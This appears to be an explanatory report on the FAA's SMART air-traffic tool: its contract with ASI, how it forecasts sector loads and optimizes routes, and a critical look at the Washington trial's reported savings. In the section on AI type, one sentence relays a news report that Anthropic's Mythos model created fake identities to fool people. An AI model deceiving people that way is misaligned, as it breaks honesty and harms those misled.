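The FAA had planned to choose a company by the end of May. It announced its choice on June 22, nine days after The Air Current named ASI as the likely winner. Palantir lost the competition but was already working on a separate FAA project that uses AI to reduce close calls on runways, Pawlyk reports.

The airlines welcomed the award. In the FAA announcement, Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, called SMART "an encouraging step forward" and said people had talked about such a program for decades. He said airlines were working closely with the FAA "to ensure SMART will provide more efficient routings". But airlines had privately told the FAA they were worried about how the agency would choose which flights to move.

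Initial operations were due to begin in the fall, according to the announcement. Daleo reported that Steve Fulton, a senior adviser at the FAA, said they would start with en route traffic at 24,000 feet and above. An FAA official called this first stage "operational validation" and said full use would come at the end of 2028, according to Guisbond, a reporter at The Air Current. ASI expected to have both SMART and FMDS in place sooner, within 12 to 24 months, according to Nextgov's *FAA awards software and AI contract* (2026).

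The FAA kept to its autumn date. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency launched SMART on September 21, 91 days after it awarded the contract.

### What the $875 million buys

The $875 million contract covers two complementary systems, SMART and FMDS, with FMDS supplying flight data to SMART, according to Guisbond. But news reports often attribute the whole sum to SMART. Rose, for instance, describes the contract as one to build SMART. The FAA's announcement doesn't give a price for either system, and the reports by Reuters, Nextgov and Guisbond give only the total. FMDS may well account for most of it, since it has to replace 57 applications and run day and night at two sites, but that is a guess.

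The contract averages about $73 million a year over 12 years, a little over a quarter of what the FAA spent on controllers' overtime in 2025. SMART accounts for only part of the contract, and the size of its share is unknown. Comparing SMART's savings with the full $875 million therefore makes it look like worse value than it is. But counting only SMART's share leaves out the cost of FMDS, which supplies data that SMART depends on in the FAA's design.

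It is unclear how much of FMDS exists. The FAA last updated its public description of FMDS in September 2025, nine months before it hired ASI, and expected then to replace TFMS "over the next five years", or by about 2030. ASI's estimate of 12 to 24 months would bring that forward to mid-2028 at the latest. The FAA describes SMART as working alongside its existing systems, so when SMART started in September 2026, it could have used data from TFMS and other older sources even if FMDS wasn't ready.

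In 2022 the FAA listed dependence on a single vendor among the faults of TFMS, because it raised costs and limited competition. But it has now given one small company, ASI, a 12-year contract for both the replacement for TFMS and the replacement's main enhancement. The 2022 design divided FMDS into independent services so that several companies could supply them. The FAA could still avoid the same problem by buying some of these services from ASI's competitors, if the contract allows it. If it doesn't, switching suppliers will get harder as traffic managers come to rely on ASI's forecasts.

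### The separate $12.5 billion

The contract is distinct from the $12.5 billion that Congress provided in July 2025 to modernize air traffic control. That money is mainly for equipment and buildings. By April 2026, according to Flying Magazine, the FAA had replaced half of its old copper wiring and upgraded more than 3,000 of a planned 27,000 radios, and contractors were installing 612 new radars. Peraton, a government technology contractor, oversees the modernization program.

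Duffy said at the April conference that the FAA didn't have the money to deploy SMART, because Congress had reserved the $12.5 billion for particular projects, which didn't include software. Two months later the agency signed the contract with ASI. It didn't explain in its announcement what had changed. Combining SMART with FMDS may have made it easier to fund, since the law already required the FAA to replace TFMS.

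Nextgov reports that the agency has called the $12.5 billion a "down payment". In April it was still lobbying Congress for another $20 billion, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). When the contract was awarded, Reuters reported the additional request as $10 billion.

### Did the FAA move too fast?

The FAA began using SMART just over five months after news of it first appeared. Bianco, a former FAA air traffic manager, thought that kind of schedule too short for a system that affects safety. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, written for Leeham News in May 2026, Bianco compared SMART with ACAS X, which warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them how to avoid it. Developers used computer optimization to work out its advice, which pilots follow even when it contradicts the controller. ACAS X took 15 years to get from early research into service, including long periods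 of simulation and flight testing. It "did not arrive on a four-month timeline", Bianco wrote. At the time, the FAA planned to choose a company for SMART at the end of May and start using its software in September. The FAA made its choice three weeks late but didn't move the start date.

Bianco objects to how little time there was for verification, not to AI in aviation. He thinks much of the public worry about SMART is misplaced.

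Fifteen years is too strict a standard for SMART, though. ACAS X gives advice seconds before a possible collision, when nobody has time to check it, whereas SMART's recommendations normally come early enough for people to check. Bianco credits the success of ACAS X partly to the narrow limits on its authority, and SMART has even less authority. SMART instead needs tests of how often its forecasts are right and what happens when its input data are wrong or missing. ASI could do much of that quickly by running the software on recorded traffic, but this wouldn't show how managers will respond to the recommendations or whether the managers' changes will cause congestion elsewhere.

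Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence (ASI), said at the award that the FAA was adopting "commercially proven technology". The company's *ASI Selected by FAA to Modernize the National Airspace System* (2026) cites the technology's use by major airlines and the US Air Force. The bidders had started work well before the award. Bedford said three vendors had built "digital twins", or detailed computer models, of the whole US airspace by April 21.

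These are good reasons to think that ASI didn't build SMART from nothing in 91 days, but they are weaker evidence that the finished tool was ready. Alaska Airlines' experience shows that the software can find better routes for dispatchers, but the FAA also has to divide scarce airspace among competing airlines, which Alaska doesn't. Two copies of the FAA announcement also differ on how finished the product was. In the copy on the Department of Transportation's website, Duffy is pleased to "begin deploying" the two platforms, while in the copy on the FAA's website he is pleased to "begin developing" them.

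The FAA also had reason to worry about moving too slowly. NextGen, its previous modernization program, had a budget of $36 billion over two decades and delivered 16% of its promised benefits, according to a government watchdog cited by Flying Magazine. FMDS took more than five and a half years to go from the first market survey to a contract, and the aging TFMS stayed in service throughout.

When the contest became public, The Next Web suggested that an autumn start would mean either a very compressed schedule or a demonstration version. The result was partly both. The FAA started on time but only around one city, with full use still two years away. Fifty days after that start, it announced the extension to all 22 en route centers. A limited start is a sensible way to test software quickly, as long as the agency learns from the results before expanding.

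## How SMART turns data into a recommended route

According to the FAA, SMART shortened a flight from Tampa to Dallas by 42 minutes. This is probably the cargo flight to Dallas–Fort Worth that the agency described to The Dallas Morning News, for which SMART recommended a shorter and faster route. The FAA didn't identify that flight, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), so outsiders can't check the time saved against the two routes. The flight is still a useful example of how the software works, step by step. The two cities and the 42 minutes come from the FAA, while the sectors, clock times and traffic counts below are illustrative.

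Forty-two minutes is a very large saving on this route. The two airports are about 810 nautical miles apart, or roughly two hours by jet, and the FAA puts the average saving at 10 minutes per rerouted flight. A jet at cruising speed covers about 315 nautical miles in 42 minutes, and even a detour through Nashville would add only about 270 to the direct route. The original route must therefore have been very indirect, most likely because of storms, unless the 42 minutes include waiting that the flight avoided.

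### The data

Ryan reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. The FAA's fact sheet also lists airline schedules, airport capacity, airspace conditions and "operational constraints". The data cover both demand and capacity, which SMART has to compare. This coverage matters more than the number of streams, since a single weather service could supply dozens.

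| Data | Helps to forecast | For the Tampa flight (illustration, Eastern time) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule and flight plan | Demand | Takeoff at 2:00, direct route over the Gulf and Louisiana |
| Positions of aircraft | Demand | The aircraft has already landed in Tampa, so 2:00 is realistic |
| Winds | Demand | A 40-knot headwind |
| Storm forecast | Capacity | Storms over part of Louisiana from 3:15 to 3:45 |
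| Controller staffing | Capacity | Enough controllers to keep every sector open |

The streams are hard to combine because they can contradict each other. If the aircraft were still on its way to Tampa and running 20 minutes late, the airline would know this before it changed the flight plan. Until then, software that relied on the flight plan would place the aircraft in every sector along the route 20 minutes too early. The FAA hopes to avoid such errors by giving its staff and the airlines the same information.

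### Predicting each flight and counting the traffic

Next, the software has to predict where each flight will be at each moment. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* calls SMART's method "high-fidelity 4D modelling". The four dimensions are latitude, longitude, altitude and time.

The usual method starts from the expected takeoff time. The software applies a typical climb for the type of aircraft, moves the flight along its planned route at cruising speed, corrects for the wind, and adds a typical descent. If the Tampa flight cruises at 450 knots into a 40-knot headwind, it covers 410 nautical miles an hour over the ground. If we ignore the slower climb, it reaches a sector boundary 550 nautical miles away after about 80 minutes, at 3:20. If the headwind is 60 knots instead, it gets there four minutes later.

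A prediction like this shows when the flight will enter and leave each sector. Once the software has made one for every flight, it can count how many flights will be in each sector during each slot of, say, 15 minutes. The Tampa flight adds one to the Louisiana sector's count for 3:15 to 3:30.

The software then compares each count with the sector's capacity. The FAA's handbook for its facilities gives baseline limits that depend on how long flights take to cross a sector. The limit is five aircraft at a time if they cross in three minutes, and 18 if they take 11 minutes or more. Managers can adjust these limits for local conditions.

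The FAA's older traffic-flow system already makes this comparison and warns managers about sectors that are likely to exceed their limits. SMART is supposed to forecast better and suggest what to do.

### Why longer forecasts are less reliable

When an aircraft is cruising 20 minutes from a sector, its position and speed are known, and not much can change. Two hours before reaching the sector, it may still be at the gate, where a late passenger or a mechanical check can easily delay it by 15 minutes. Six hours before, it may not have started its previous flight, and the airline may not have chosen a route.

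These errors soon become as large as the slots. Suppose a flight is due in the middle of a 15-minute slot and the errors in its arrival time follow a bell curve. The flight will fall outside its slot about 1.2% of the time if the standard deviation is three minutes, and 45% of the time if it is ten minutes.

When many flights have independent errors, some cancel out, but the count is still uncertain. Suppose 30 flights might be in a sector during a slot, and each has an even chance of being there. The average is 15, which is below a limit of 18, but there is about a 10% chance that 19 or more will turn up. A manager who sees only the average can't tell how likely the sector is to exceed its limit. The FAA promises "predictive insights" on demand, capacity and weather, but doesn't mention whether managers see the odds that a forecast is wrong.

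Errors in the weather forecast are worse because they affect many flights at once. If a line of storms moves 30 miles farther east than expected, every flight in the area needs a different route. Forecasters can often tell in the morning that storms are likely over Louisiana that afternoon, but they generally can't tell that early where the gaps between the storms will be.

### Storms and closed airspace

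Traffic managers have to describe a storm in a way that many facilities and airlines can act on. The FAA's *Section 16. Severe Weather Avoidance Plan (SWAP)* advises the agency's centers to share maps of the affected airspace, possible route closures and alternatives from a "playbook" of prepared routes. The simplest way to mark that airspace is to draw a large rectangle around the storms and send everyone around it, but storms have irregular edges, and aircraft could sometimes use the gaps between them.

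Suppose a line of storms 200 nautical miles long lies across the Tampa flight's direct route, centered on it. The FAA advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from a severe thunderstorm, so the flight has to move 120 miles off course to go around the end of the line. If it turns off 200 miles before the storms and rejoins the direct route 200 miles after them, the detour adds 66 miles, or about nine minutes. If the line has a gap centered 30 miles from the direct route, going through it adds less than five miles, or well under a minute.

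If the gap between two storms is 50 miles wide, a 20-mile margin on each side leaves a 10-mile corridor. That may be enough for one stream of traffic, but if each storm grows by five miles, the corridor closes. NASA had this problem in its trial with American Airlines and changed its software to avoid narrow gaps.

The rectangle is therefore wasteful, but it gives the storms room to move during the hours between the decision and the flight. Replacing it with an accurate outline helps only if the outline will still be accurate when the aircraft arrives. This is difficult for SMART because the FAA wants to settle routes before flights leave the gate, but the best time to judge a gap is shortly before the aircraft reaches it.

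Updating the forecast often partly solves this problem. According to the FAA, SMART does so throughout the day and revises its recommendations as conditions change. If the Tampa flight's original route went around a closure that was no longer needed, an updated forecast would have been enough to find a large saving. Much of the benefit of NASA's tool came from finding unnecessary detours, so this is a plausible explanation for the 42 minutes, though the FAA hasn't confirmed it.

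### The optimization problem

Once the software finds an overloaded sector, it has to look for alternatives. Neither ASI nor the FAA appears to have published the algorithm SMART uses for this. But researchers have studied the problem for decades, and Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson gave it a standard mathematical form in *The Air Traffic Flow Management Problem with Enroute Capacities* (1998).

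In a simplified version, each flight f has a list of options, and each option o combines a route with a departure time. The cost of giving flight f option o is c(f,o). The variable x(f,o) is 1 if flight f gets option o and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

minimize Σ c(f,o) · x(f,o), summed over all flights and options,

under two conditions:

- For every flight f, the sum of x(f,o) over its options is exactly 1, so each flight gets one route and one departure time.
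- For every sector s and time slot t, the sum of x(f,o) over all the options that would put a flight in sector s during slot t is at most the capacity of s in t.

Airports have the same kind of limits on takeoffs and landings. Another condition carries a flight's delay over to the aircraft's next flight.

A flight with three possible routes and five possible departure times has 15 options. Ten such flights have about 577 billion combinations, and the FAA handles thousands of times as many flights every day. No computer can try every combination, so how the problem is written down matters a lot.

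Bertsimas and Stock Patterson's main idea was to ask whether a flight has entered a given sector *by* a certain time, instead of whether it enters *at* that time. The number of aircraft in a sector is then the number that have entered it minus the number that have moved on to the next. Computers usually start on such problems by solving an easier version that allows fractions, as if half a flight could leave at 2:00 and the other half at 2:15. With the "by" formulation, the easier version often produces whole flights anyway, which leaves the computer little left to do. This allowed them to solve realistic cases with several thousand flights. Their basic model kept routes fixed and chose only how long to delay each flight on the ground or in the air, but they also showed how to add reroutes.

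SMART may use a different method, such as considering one flight at a time and looking for a better route through whatever space is left. This method is faster and easier to explain to a manager, but it can miss solutions that require moving two flights together.

### A worked example

Suppose a storm cuts the Louisiana sector's capacity from six flights per 15-minute slot to three for half an hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, these numbers are smaller than a real sector's, and each flight is in the sector for only one slot.

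| Slot | Flights planned | Capacity in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 3:15–3:30 | 5 | 3 |
| 3:30–3:45 | 3 | 3 |
| 3:45–4:00 | 3 | 6 |

The first slot has two more flights than it can handle. The second is already full, so the two extra flights move to the third, and each waits 30 minutes on the ground.

Two of the five flights in the first slot could also go through a sector to the north. The detour would add 8 minutes to the Tampa flight and 20 to the other. Waiting on the ground is cheaper than flying, so each minute on the ground counts here as one unit and each extra minute in the air as two.

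| Plan | Minutes on the ground | Extra minutes in the air | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold two flights | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reroute both flights | 0 | 28 | 56 |
| Reroute the Tampa flight, hold the other | 30 | 8 | 46 |

The third plan has the lowest cost. It reroutes the Tampa flight, because its detour is short, and holds the other, because 20 extra minutes in the air would cost 40 units and waiting costs 30. The choice also depends on how much room the sector to the north has. If it can take only one more flight, the second plan is impossible. If it can't take any, both flights have to wait, and the cost rises to 60.

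Now suppose the storm clears 15 minutes sooner, so the second slot has its normal capacity of six. Holding both flights for 15 minutes each then has a total cost of 30, while rerouting the Tampa flight and holding the other costs 31. Holding both is now the best plan, but only by one unit. Software that continuously updates its forecasts could switch repeatedly between such plans, and dispatchers would have to recalculate the fuel each time. A practical system needs a rule against changing its advice for so small a gain.

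In this example, the recommended route makes the Tampa flight eight minutes longer than the direct one, but the FAA could still truthfully report a large saving. If the airline had originally filed a route 50 minutes longer than the direct one, the recommended route would save 42 minutes. The size of the saving depends as much on the airline's original plan as on the quality of the recommendation.

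### What kind of AI SMART uses

The FAA's fact sheet describes SMART as a cloud-based platform that works "using AI", but doesn't name a type of model. FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reports that AI and cloud computing would help predict flight paths more accurately and remove conflicts between schedules. ASI's airline product, Flyways, learns from past conditions and dispatchers' decisions, so SMART probably uses machine learning too.

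SMART most likely combines machine learning with optimization. Machine learning is good at forecasting, for example, how late a flight will take off or how many aircraft a sector can take with storms on one side. Optimization of the kind described above then chooses among the possible routes and times. People often call both "AI", but they go wrong in different ways. Anyone with the data can check in advance whether an optimized plan keeps every sector within its stated capacity. The only way to test learned forecasts is to compare many of them with what happened, preferably including days with unusual weather, when past data are a poor guide.

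Neither job needs a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and neither the FAA nor ASI seems to have described SMART as containing one. ASI could still have added one, for instance to explain recommendations in plain English.

The difference matters because people can easily apply worries about one kind of AI to another. In an October 2026 letter to the FAA about SMART, a group of lawmakers raised concerns about recent "unpredictable behavior from AI systems" (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They cited a news report that Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, had created fake identities to fool people. Mythos is a language model that can act on its own, and forecasting software of the kind SMART appears to be wouldn't fail like that. It is more likely to use an outdated flight plan or overestimate how many aircraft can get past a storm. The lawmakers also complained that the government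 had disclosed little about how it tested the AI systems underlying SMART, a complaint that applies to either kind of AI.

### From recommendation to new route

Pope reports that FAA specialists at the SMART center in Washington review the data and decide what to send to the Command Center. Recommendations then go to local managers, who can decline them.

Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. Ars Technica wrote that local air traffic controllers can accept or reject the recommendations, and PhocusWire wrote that SMART makes its recommendations to controllers. Ryan and Pope both say local managers decide, which fits better with how the FAA divides the work between controllers and traffic managers.

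Managers can have good reasons to decline. For the Tampa flight, a manager at a center along the new route might know that a radio is faulty or that a trainee is about to take over a sector, and the software may have no data on either. The right to decline protects against bad advice only if managers have the time and confidence to use it.

Agreement is harder for a long flight because it crosses several centers. If three centers have to agree to the Tampa flight's new route, and each independently accepts 90% of the routes it receives, all three will accept only 73% of the time. The Command Center could settle disagreements. The FAA's severe-weather rules make it the "final approving authority for traffic flows and reroutes", so a local manager can presumably decline a SMART recommendation but not a reroute that the Command Center has ordered because of a storm. The FAA hasn't explained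 how the right to decline fits with the Command Center's authority. If local managers see a SMART recommendation as an order from headquarters, while specialists see it as good advice, the managers are unlikely to use their right to decline.

After the managers accept a route, the airline's dispatcher checks the fuel, the weather along the route and the airports where the flight could divert, and can object if the route doesn't work. The FAA describes SMART as a way for airlines and the agency to "identify and agree on" routes, but the steps that Ryan and Pope report don't include the airlines. It isn't clear whether dispatchers see a recommendation while it is still open to discussion or only after the FAA has settled on it. Finally, a controller clears the crew to fly the new route and keeps the aircraft apart from others, as on any other flight.

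If the specialists, the Command Center and the local managers each need ten minutes, half an hour passes before the dispatcher starts work. That delay hardly matters for a recommendation made six hours before takeoff, but with 90 minutes to go, it uses up a third of the time, and a gap in the storms may have closed. NASA's trial had fewer steps, and its users still lost much of the possible saving to delay.

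### How far ahead and how high

The people promoting SMART have given very different figures for how far ahead it can forecast.

| Date in 2026 | Who | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| April | Transportation Secretary Duffy | An hour and a half to two hours |
| April | Frank Matus of Thales, a bidder for the contract | Six months down to a few hours |
| June | FAA, announcing the contract | Days, weeks and months |
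| September | FAA, starting operations | Hours or days |

PhocusWire describes SMART and FMDS as separate systems, and some of the confusion comes from treating them as one. FMDS is expected to forecast conditions months ahead from airline schedules, historic weather patterns, airport capacity and known constraints such as runway construction. The FAA would then work with airlines to thin out their schedules where it expects trouble. SMART advises on routes and departure times before flights leave the gate. However, FLYING reported that transportation officials expected SMART itself to predict conditions up to six months ahead.

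Forecasting months ahead and forecasting hours ahead are different tasks, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The results published so far are about reroutes. In Ryan's account of the expansion, the FAA reports how many flights SMART helped to reroute and how much time and fuel they saved, but not the time between the recommendation and the flight. Choosing a route around a storm usually means working hours ahead, so the evidence is about short-range forecasts. A forecast made in September for the following March couldn't have been checked by November.

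It is also unclear whether SMART is still limited to en route traffic at 24,000 feet and above, where the FAA had planned to start. When the agency began using SMART in September, it said the first stage covered flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. In November it described the expansion by en route center.

The Tampa flight would fit either way, since a jet on a two-hour trip spends most of its time above 24,000 feet. The limit matters more for short flights, which may barely climb that high, and for the crowded airspace around airports. Ars Technica reported that SMART should also work out the best order for arriving aircraft. It could start while they are at cruising altitude, by adjusting when each one begins its descent. But the aircraft then descend below the limit, where the approach controllers' workload also determines how many can land. If SMART doesn't forecast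 traffic there, it could send an airport more arrivals than the controllers can handle, even if the aircraft arrive in a good order.

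## The Washington trial and its reported savings

The FAA began using SMART on September 21, 2026, for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. By November 10, according to Ryan, the agency was crediting the tool with a part in 180 reroutes, which on average had each saved 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. These savings are plausible but small, and the FAA doesn't seem to have published the baseline it used to calculate them. The agency had promised a 90-day test before any wider use but announced national use after 50 days.

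### What the FAA switched on

Aero Crew News' *FAA Launches AI Traffic Management System at Three DC-Area Airports* (2026) described a "soft launch" that began at the Command Center in Warrenton. SMART's users were the FAA specialists who reviewed its output, the Command Center's staff and the managers of the facilities that received recommendations.

Some coverage made the launch sound bigger than it was. Klawans (2026) wrote in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* that control towers at major airports were already using the tool, but also explained that the Command Center sends its recommendations to towers and other facilities, which may ignore them.

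Six days before the launch, Bedford told a House subcommittee that SMART would adjust departure times, routes and "timing at designated points enroute", according to Airways Magazine's *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment*. The last means having an aircraft reach a certain point at a certain time, which a crew can do by speeding up or slowing down. The magazine also cites a Reuters report that the FAA would first use SMART to reschedule flights canceled by bad weather. Results from the first 50 days cover only reroutes, so either the plan changed or the FAA hasn't reported on the rest.

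The FAA doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it started with Washington. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the plan on September 17, described the area as "one of the nation's busiest corridors". Other likely reasons are that the three airports share airspace, so a change for one can affect the others, that they are within about 50 miles of each other, an area small enough for a few specialists to watch, and that the Command Center is less than an hour's drive away.

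Washington is politically sensitive too. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people, and the outrage led to the current modernization program. SMART would almost certainly not have prevented that collision, because it doesn't keep individual aircraft apart.

### The airlines' questions

On September 18, three days before the launch, Politico reported that after about three months of almost weekly meetings with the FAA, airlines still couldn't get answers on whether they could opt out, whether they needed to train their staff, or whether controllers would use the AI. One industry official said people had been "freaking out". Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026) summarizes the report.

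The airlines also feared that the FAA would cancel and reschedule more flights to relieve bottlenecks. This fear was reasonable because canceled flights don't count as delayed, so software designed only to reduce delay could recommend too many cancellations unless its designers penalize them heavily enough.

Some of these worries had surfaced by June, when Reuters reported that airlines privately doubted the system could be ready by the fall. Bedford has also said that SMART isn't meant to "nationalise" airline schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*.

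The mood improved when FAA officials told the industry that they would use the tool only in a limited way at first. This made the questions less urgent but left most of them open. *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026) later at least partly answered the question about opting out. It reports that once local facilities accept a reroute, the FAA sends it to the airline, which can decline it for that flight. It is less clear whether an airline can also refuse a later departure time, since the FAA already imposes those in ground delay programs.

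### What 180 flights amount to

The FAA's averages give these totals:

| | Over 50 days | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Flights rerouted | 180 | 3.6 |
| Flying time saved | 30 hours | 36 minutes |
| Fuel saved | 14,400 gallons | 288 gallons |

The three airports together have more than 2,000 takeoffs and landings on an ordinary day. If all 180 flights used these airports, SMART rerouted fewer than one flight in 500. The time saved averages about one second per flight across all the airports' traffic.

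At $3 a gallon, the fuel saved over the whole period was worth about $43,000, or $240 per rerouted flight, which is $1.60 per passenger on a full 150-seat aircraft. When the trial began, Duffy said SMART would "slash those frustrating delays", reduce stress on controllers and lower travel prices, Ryan reported. The FAA's figures don't measure stress, and a saving this small on so few flights can't noticeably affect prices.

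The trial was too small to show that SMART reduces delays in general. Its size doesn't make it a failure, because a cautious start is supposed to be small.

Flying time and delay are also different measures. The federal government counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes after its scheduled time. Saving 10 minutes changes a flight from late to on time only if it would otherwise have arrived between 15 and 25 minutes late. A flight that would have arrived on schedule gets in early and may have to wait for a gate. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* gives the goal as "zero delays at the start of the day", a sensible goal because early delays spread to later flights. To measure progress toward it, the FAA would have to report how many morning flights left on time, with and without SMART.

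The fuel figure provides a rough check on the time saved. Eighty gallons in 10 minutes is 480 gallons an hour, but the aircraft Alaska Airlines mostly flies burn about 800 gallons an hour, which would use 80 gallons in six minutes. The two averages are consistent if many of the flights were regional jets, which burn less and are common at Reagan National. They are also consistent if about four of the 10 minutes were spent waiting at the gate, although Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, described the saving to Hurt as flight time. A list of the 180 flights by aircraft type would show which explanation is right.

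### Were they all Washington flights?

Pope places all 180 reroutes in the Washington area. But according to Hurt, the FAA had already extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and Guy put the national total at more than 200. The Tampa-to-Dallas flight that SMART reportedly shortened by 42 minutes did not pass near Washington and would better fit the October extension to Florida.

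Delta told Hurt that 29 of its flights in Atlanta took SMART reroutes around weather on November 4 alone. The totals don't show whether the 180 flights include those 29. If they do, about a sixth of the 180 came from one airline in one city on one day, and Washington's share was smaller than the headline suggests. If the 180 were all Washington flights, adding Delta's 29 gives 209, which fits Guy's "more than 200".

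The average of 3.6 flights a day is a poor guide to how the tool is used, because SMART may suggest nothing on most clear days and dozens of reroutes when a storm crosses a busy region. An evaluation should report clear days and storm days separately.

### Ten minutes compared with what?

Calculating the savings requires an estimate of how long each flight's original route would have taken, and the choice of comparison can easily change the result by a factor of two or three.

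SMART's savings look largest when compared with the flight plan the airline first filed. Suppose an airline files a detour that adds 20 minutes, and before departure SMART finds a route that removes 15 of them. Without SMART, a controller would have noticed during the flight that the storm had moved and given the crew a shortcut that saved 10 minutes. The flight saves 15 minutes compared with the filed plan, but SMART contributes only five of them. Knowing the shorter route before takeoff also lets the dispatcher load less fuel. In NASA's trial with American Airlines, the software added perhaps 10% to 20% to what flights would have saved without it.

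Some of the 29 reroutes in Atlanta might have happened without the FAA's tool. Delta is a customer of ASI and may already get similar suggestions from the company's Flyways software.

However, Guy described a benefit that an airline couldn't get by itself. She told Hurt that flights can now use airspace where "the older system would say we could not fly", because the weather information is better. If the FAA used to close too much airspace around storms and now closes less, SMART should be credited with the whole difference. The FAA could check this by counting how many crews on the new routes still had to turn aside for weather. If many did, the older restrictions were partly justified.

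The savings are also likely to be overstated if the FAA calculated them from SMART's own forecasts, because the software recommends the routes that look best, and some look best only because the forecast was wrong in their favor. Suppose 100 flights each have an alternative route that would take exactly as long as the planned one. The software's estimates of the time saved follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of five minutes, and it recommends every route that seems to save more than five minutes. It would recommend about 16 routes, with an average apparent saving of 7.6 minutes, although none would save any time.

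Alternative routes are sometimes better, so the true saving is unlikely to be zero. The bias gets smaller if analysts compare the flight's actual flying time with the old route's time, recalculated using the winds that actually blew. The FAA doesn't seem to have said whether its averages are forecasts or were measured this way.

### Flights that may have lost time

SMART is meant to relieve congestion, which often means giving some flights a longer route or a later departure so that others can move. If the FAA used it this way, some flights must have lost time, and the 10-minute average may or may not include those losses. The specialists may instead have picked only recommendations that shortened a flight, in which case the trial tested how well SMART finds shortcuts and is little evidence of how well it manages congestion.

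A reroute that helps one flight can delay others. If one in four of the 180 reroutes put an extra aircraft into a busy sector and delayed another flight by 15 minutes, those 45 delays would total 675 minutes. The net saving would fall from 1,800 minutes to 1,125, or a little over six minutes per rerouted flight.

Such side effects are probably small when there are only a few reroutes a day. Most of the reroutes NASA examined made no difference to congestion. Several dozen reroutes around one city on a stormy day are more concerning, because many flights may be heading for the same gap. Atlanta on November 4 would be a good case for the FAA to study sector by sector.

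### How many recommendations were refused

The only acceptance rate reported so far also comes from Delta, which said that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations that day. That is 86%, compared with 45% of reviewed suggestions in NASA's first trial and 32% at Alaska Airlines. The rate may be higher because SMART gives better advice. FAA specialists and the Command Center also screen the recommendations before local managers see them, which should remove many of the bad ones. Or managers may be reluctant to reject something that headquarters has sent. One day's figures, chosen by an airline that supports the project, aren't enough to show which of these explains the difference.

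The FAA doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure for Washington, or said how many recommendations its specialists discarded. Those numbers affect how much staff time the savings required. If SMART produced 210 recommendations and 180 led to reroutes, the specialists spent little time on bad advice. But if it produced 2,000 and each took five minutes to review, they spent about 167 hours on reviews to save 30 hours of flying.

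The reasons for refusals would also be useful, as they were in NASA's trial. A refusal because a center was short of controllers points to a gap in the staffing data, while one because the route crossed a closed area would indicate a more serious fault.

### How to measure the savings

The most reliable way to measure SMART's effect is to assign its recommendations at random. Once local managers had agreed to a reroute, the FAA could decide at random whether to send it to the airline. Flights whose reroutes were not sent would follow their original plans, and controllers and dispatchers could still give them any shortcut they would normally get. The difference between the two groups' average times would be SMART's effect, and nobody would have to estimate how long an unflown route would have taken.

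The analysis should include every flight in the first group, even if the airline declined the reroute. Airlines presumably turn down the reroutes that suit them least, so leaving those flights out would make the rest look too good.

The trial had enough flights for a useful comparison. Suppose that, after allowing for distance and wind, flight times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. If the FAA had rerouted only half of 180 such flights, the difference between the two groups' average times would have had a standard error of about 2.2 minutes. That is small enough to detect a true saving of 10 minutes clearly, but detecting a saving of two minutes reliably would take roughly 900 flights in each group. Even if the full 10 minutes were real, withholding 90 reroutes would have added only 15 hours of flying.

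This design is weak because flights affect each other. If SMART sends one flight through a gap and delays a flight in the other group, the second flight's delay counts as a benefit to the first. To avoid this, the FAA could randomly choose each day whether to use SMART for every flight or for none, then compare the delays of all flights, including those that never got a recommendation.

That requires much heavier use of the tool. If the average delay at the three airports varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 minutes per flight, then with 45 days of each kind, the standard error is about two minutes. The saving the FAA reported was about one second per flight across all the airports' traffic, more than a hundred times too small to detect this way. Matching days with similar weather would reduce the noise, but not nearly enough.

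A good evaluation would therefore combine methods. Randomly assigning flights would measure the direct saving, and checking the sectors along each new route would show whether the change made other flights worse off. Comparing whole days would become worthwhile once SMART affected hundreds of flights a day. The FAA could also have started the en route centers one at a time in random order, and compared those using the tool with those still waiting. Announcing the extension to all 22 centers together made that harder.

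The FAA also needs to test SMART's forecasts, which it can do without an experiment. If SMART predicted that 20 aircraft would enter a sector between 3:00 and 3:15, the FAA can look up how many did. It would have to exclude cases where managers acted on the forecast, because their actions could have prevented the predicted overload.

### Fifty days instead of ninety

According to Raw Story, Bedford said before the launch that a 90-day test would precede any wider rollout. Counted from September 21, the 90 days would have ended on December 20. SMART first expanded, to Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville, in October, at most 40 days into that period. The national announcement followed on day 50.

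The FAA could still complete the 90-day evaluation by studying the Washington flights until December 20, but the evaluation can no longer inform the decision it was supposed to come before. The missing 40 days included Thanksgiving, one of the busiest periods of the year, and perhaps the first winter storms. Even the full 90 days would have missed the summer thunderstorms that cause some of the worst congestion on the East Coast, so the original test was arguably too short as well.

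It isn't clear what SMART had to achieve to pass. In an October 9 letter calling for a pause, lawmakers asked the FAA for details of the 90-day evaluation and for the standards the system had to meet before national use. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), the November 10 announcement reported the savings but didn't answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, and House Democrats were still asking for details of the safety tests two weeks later.

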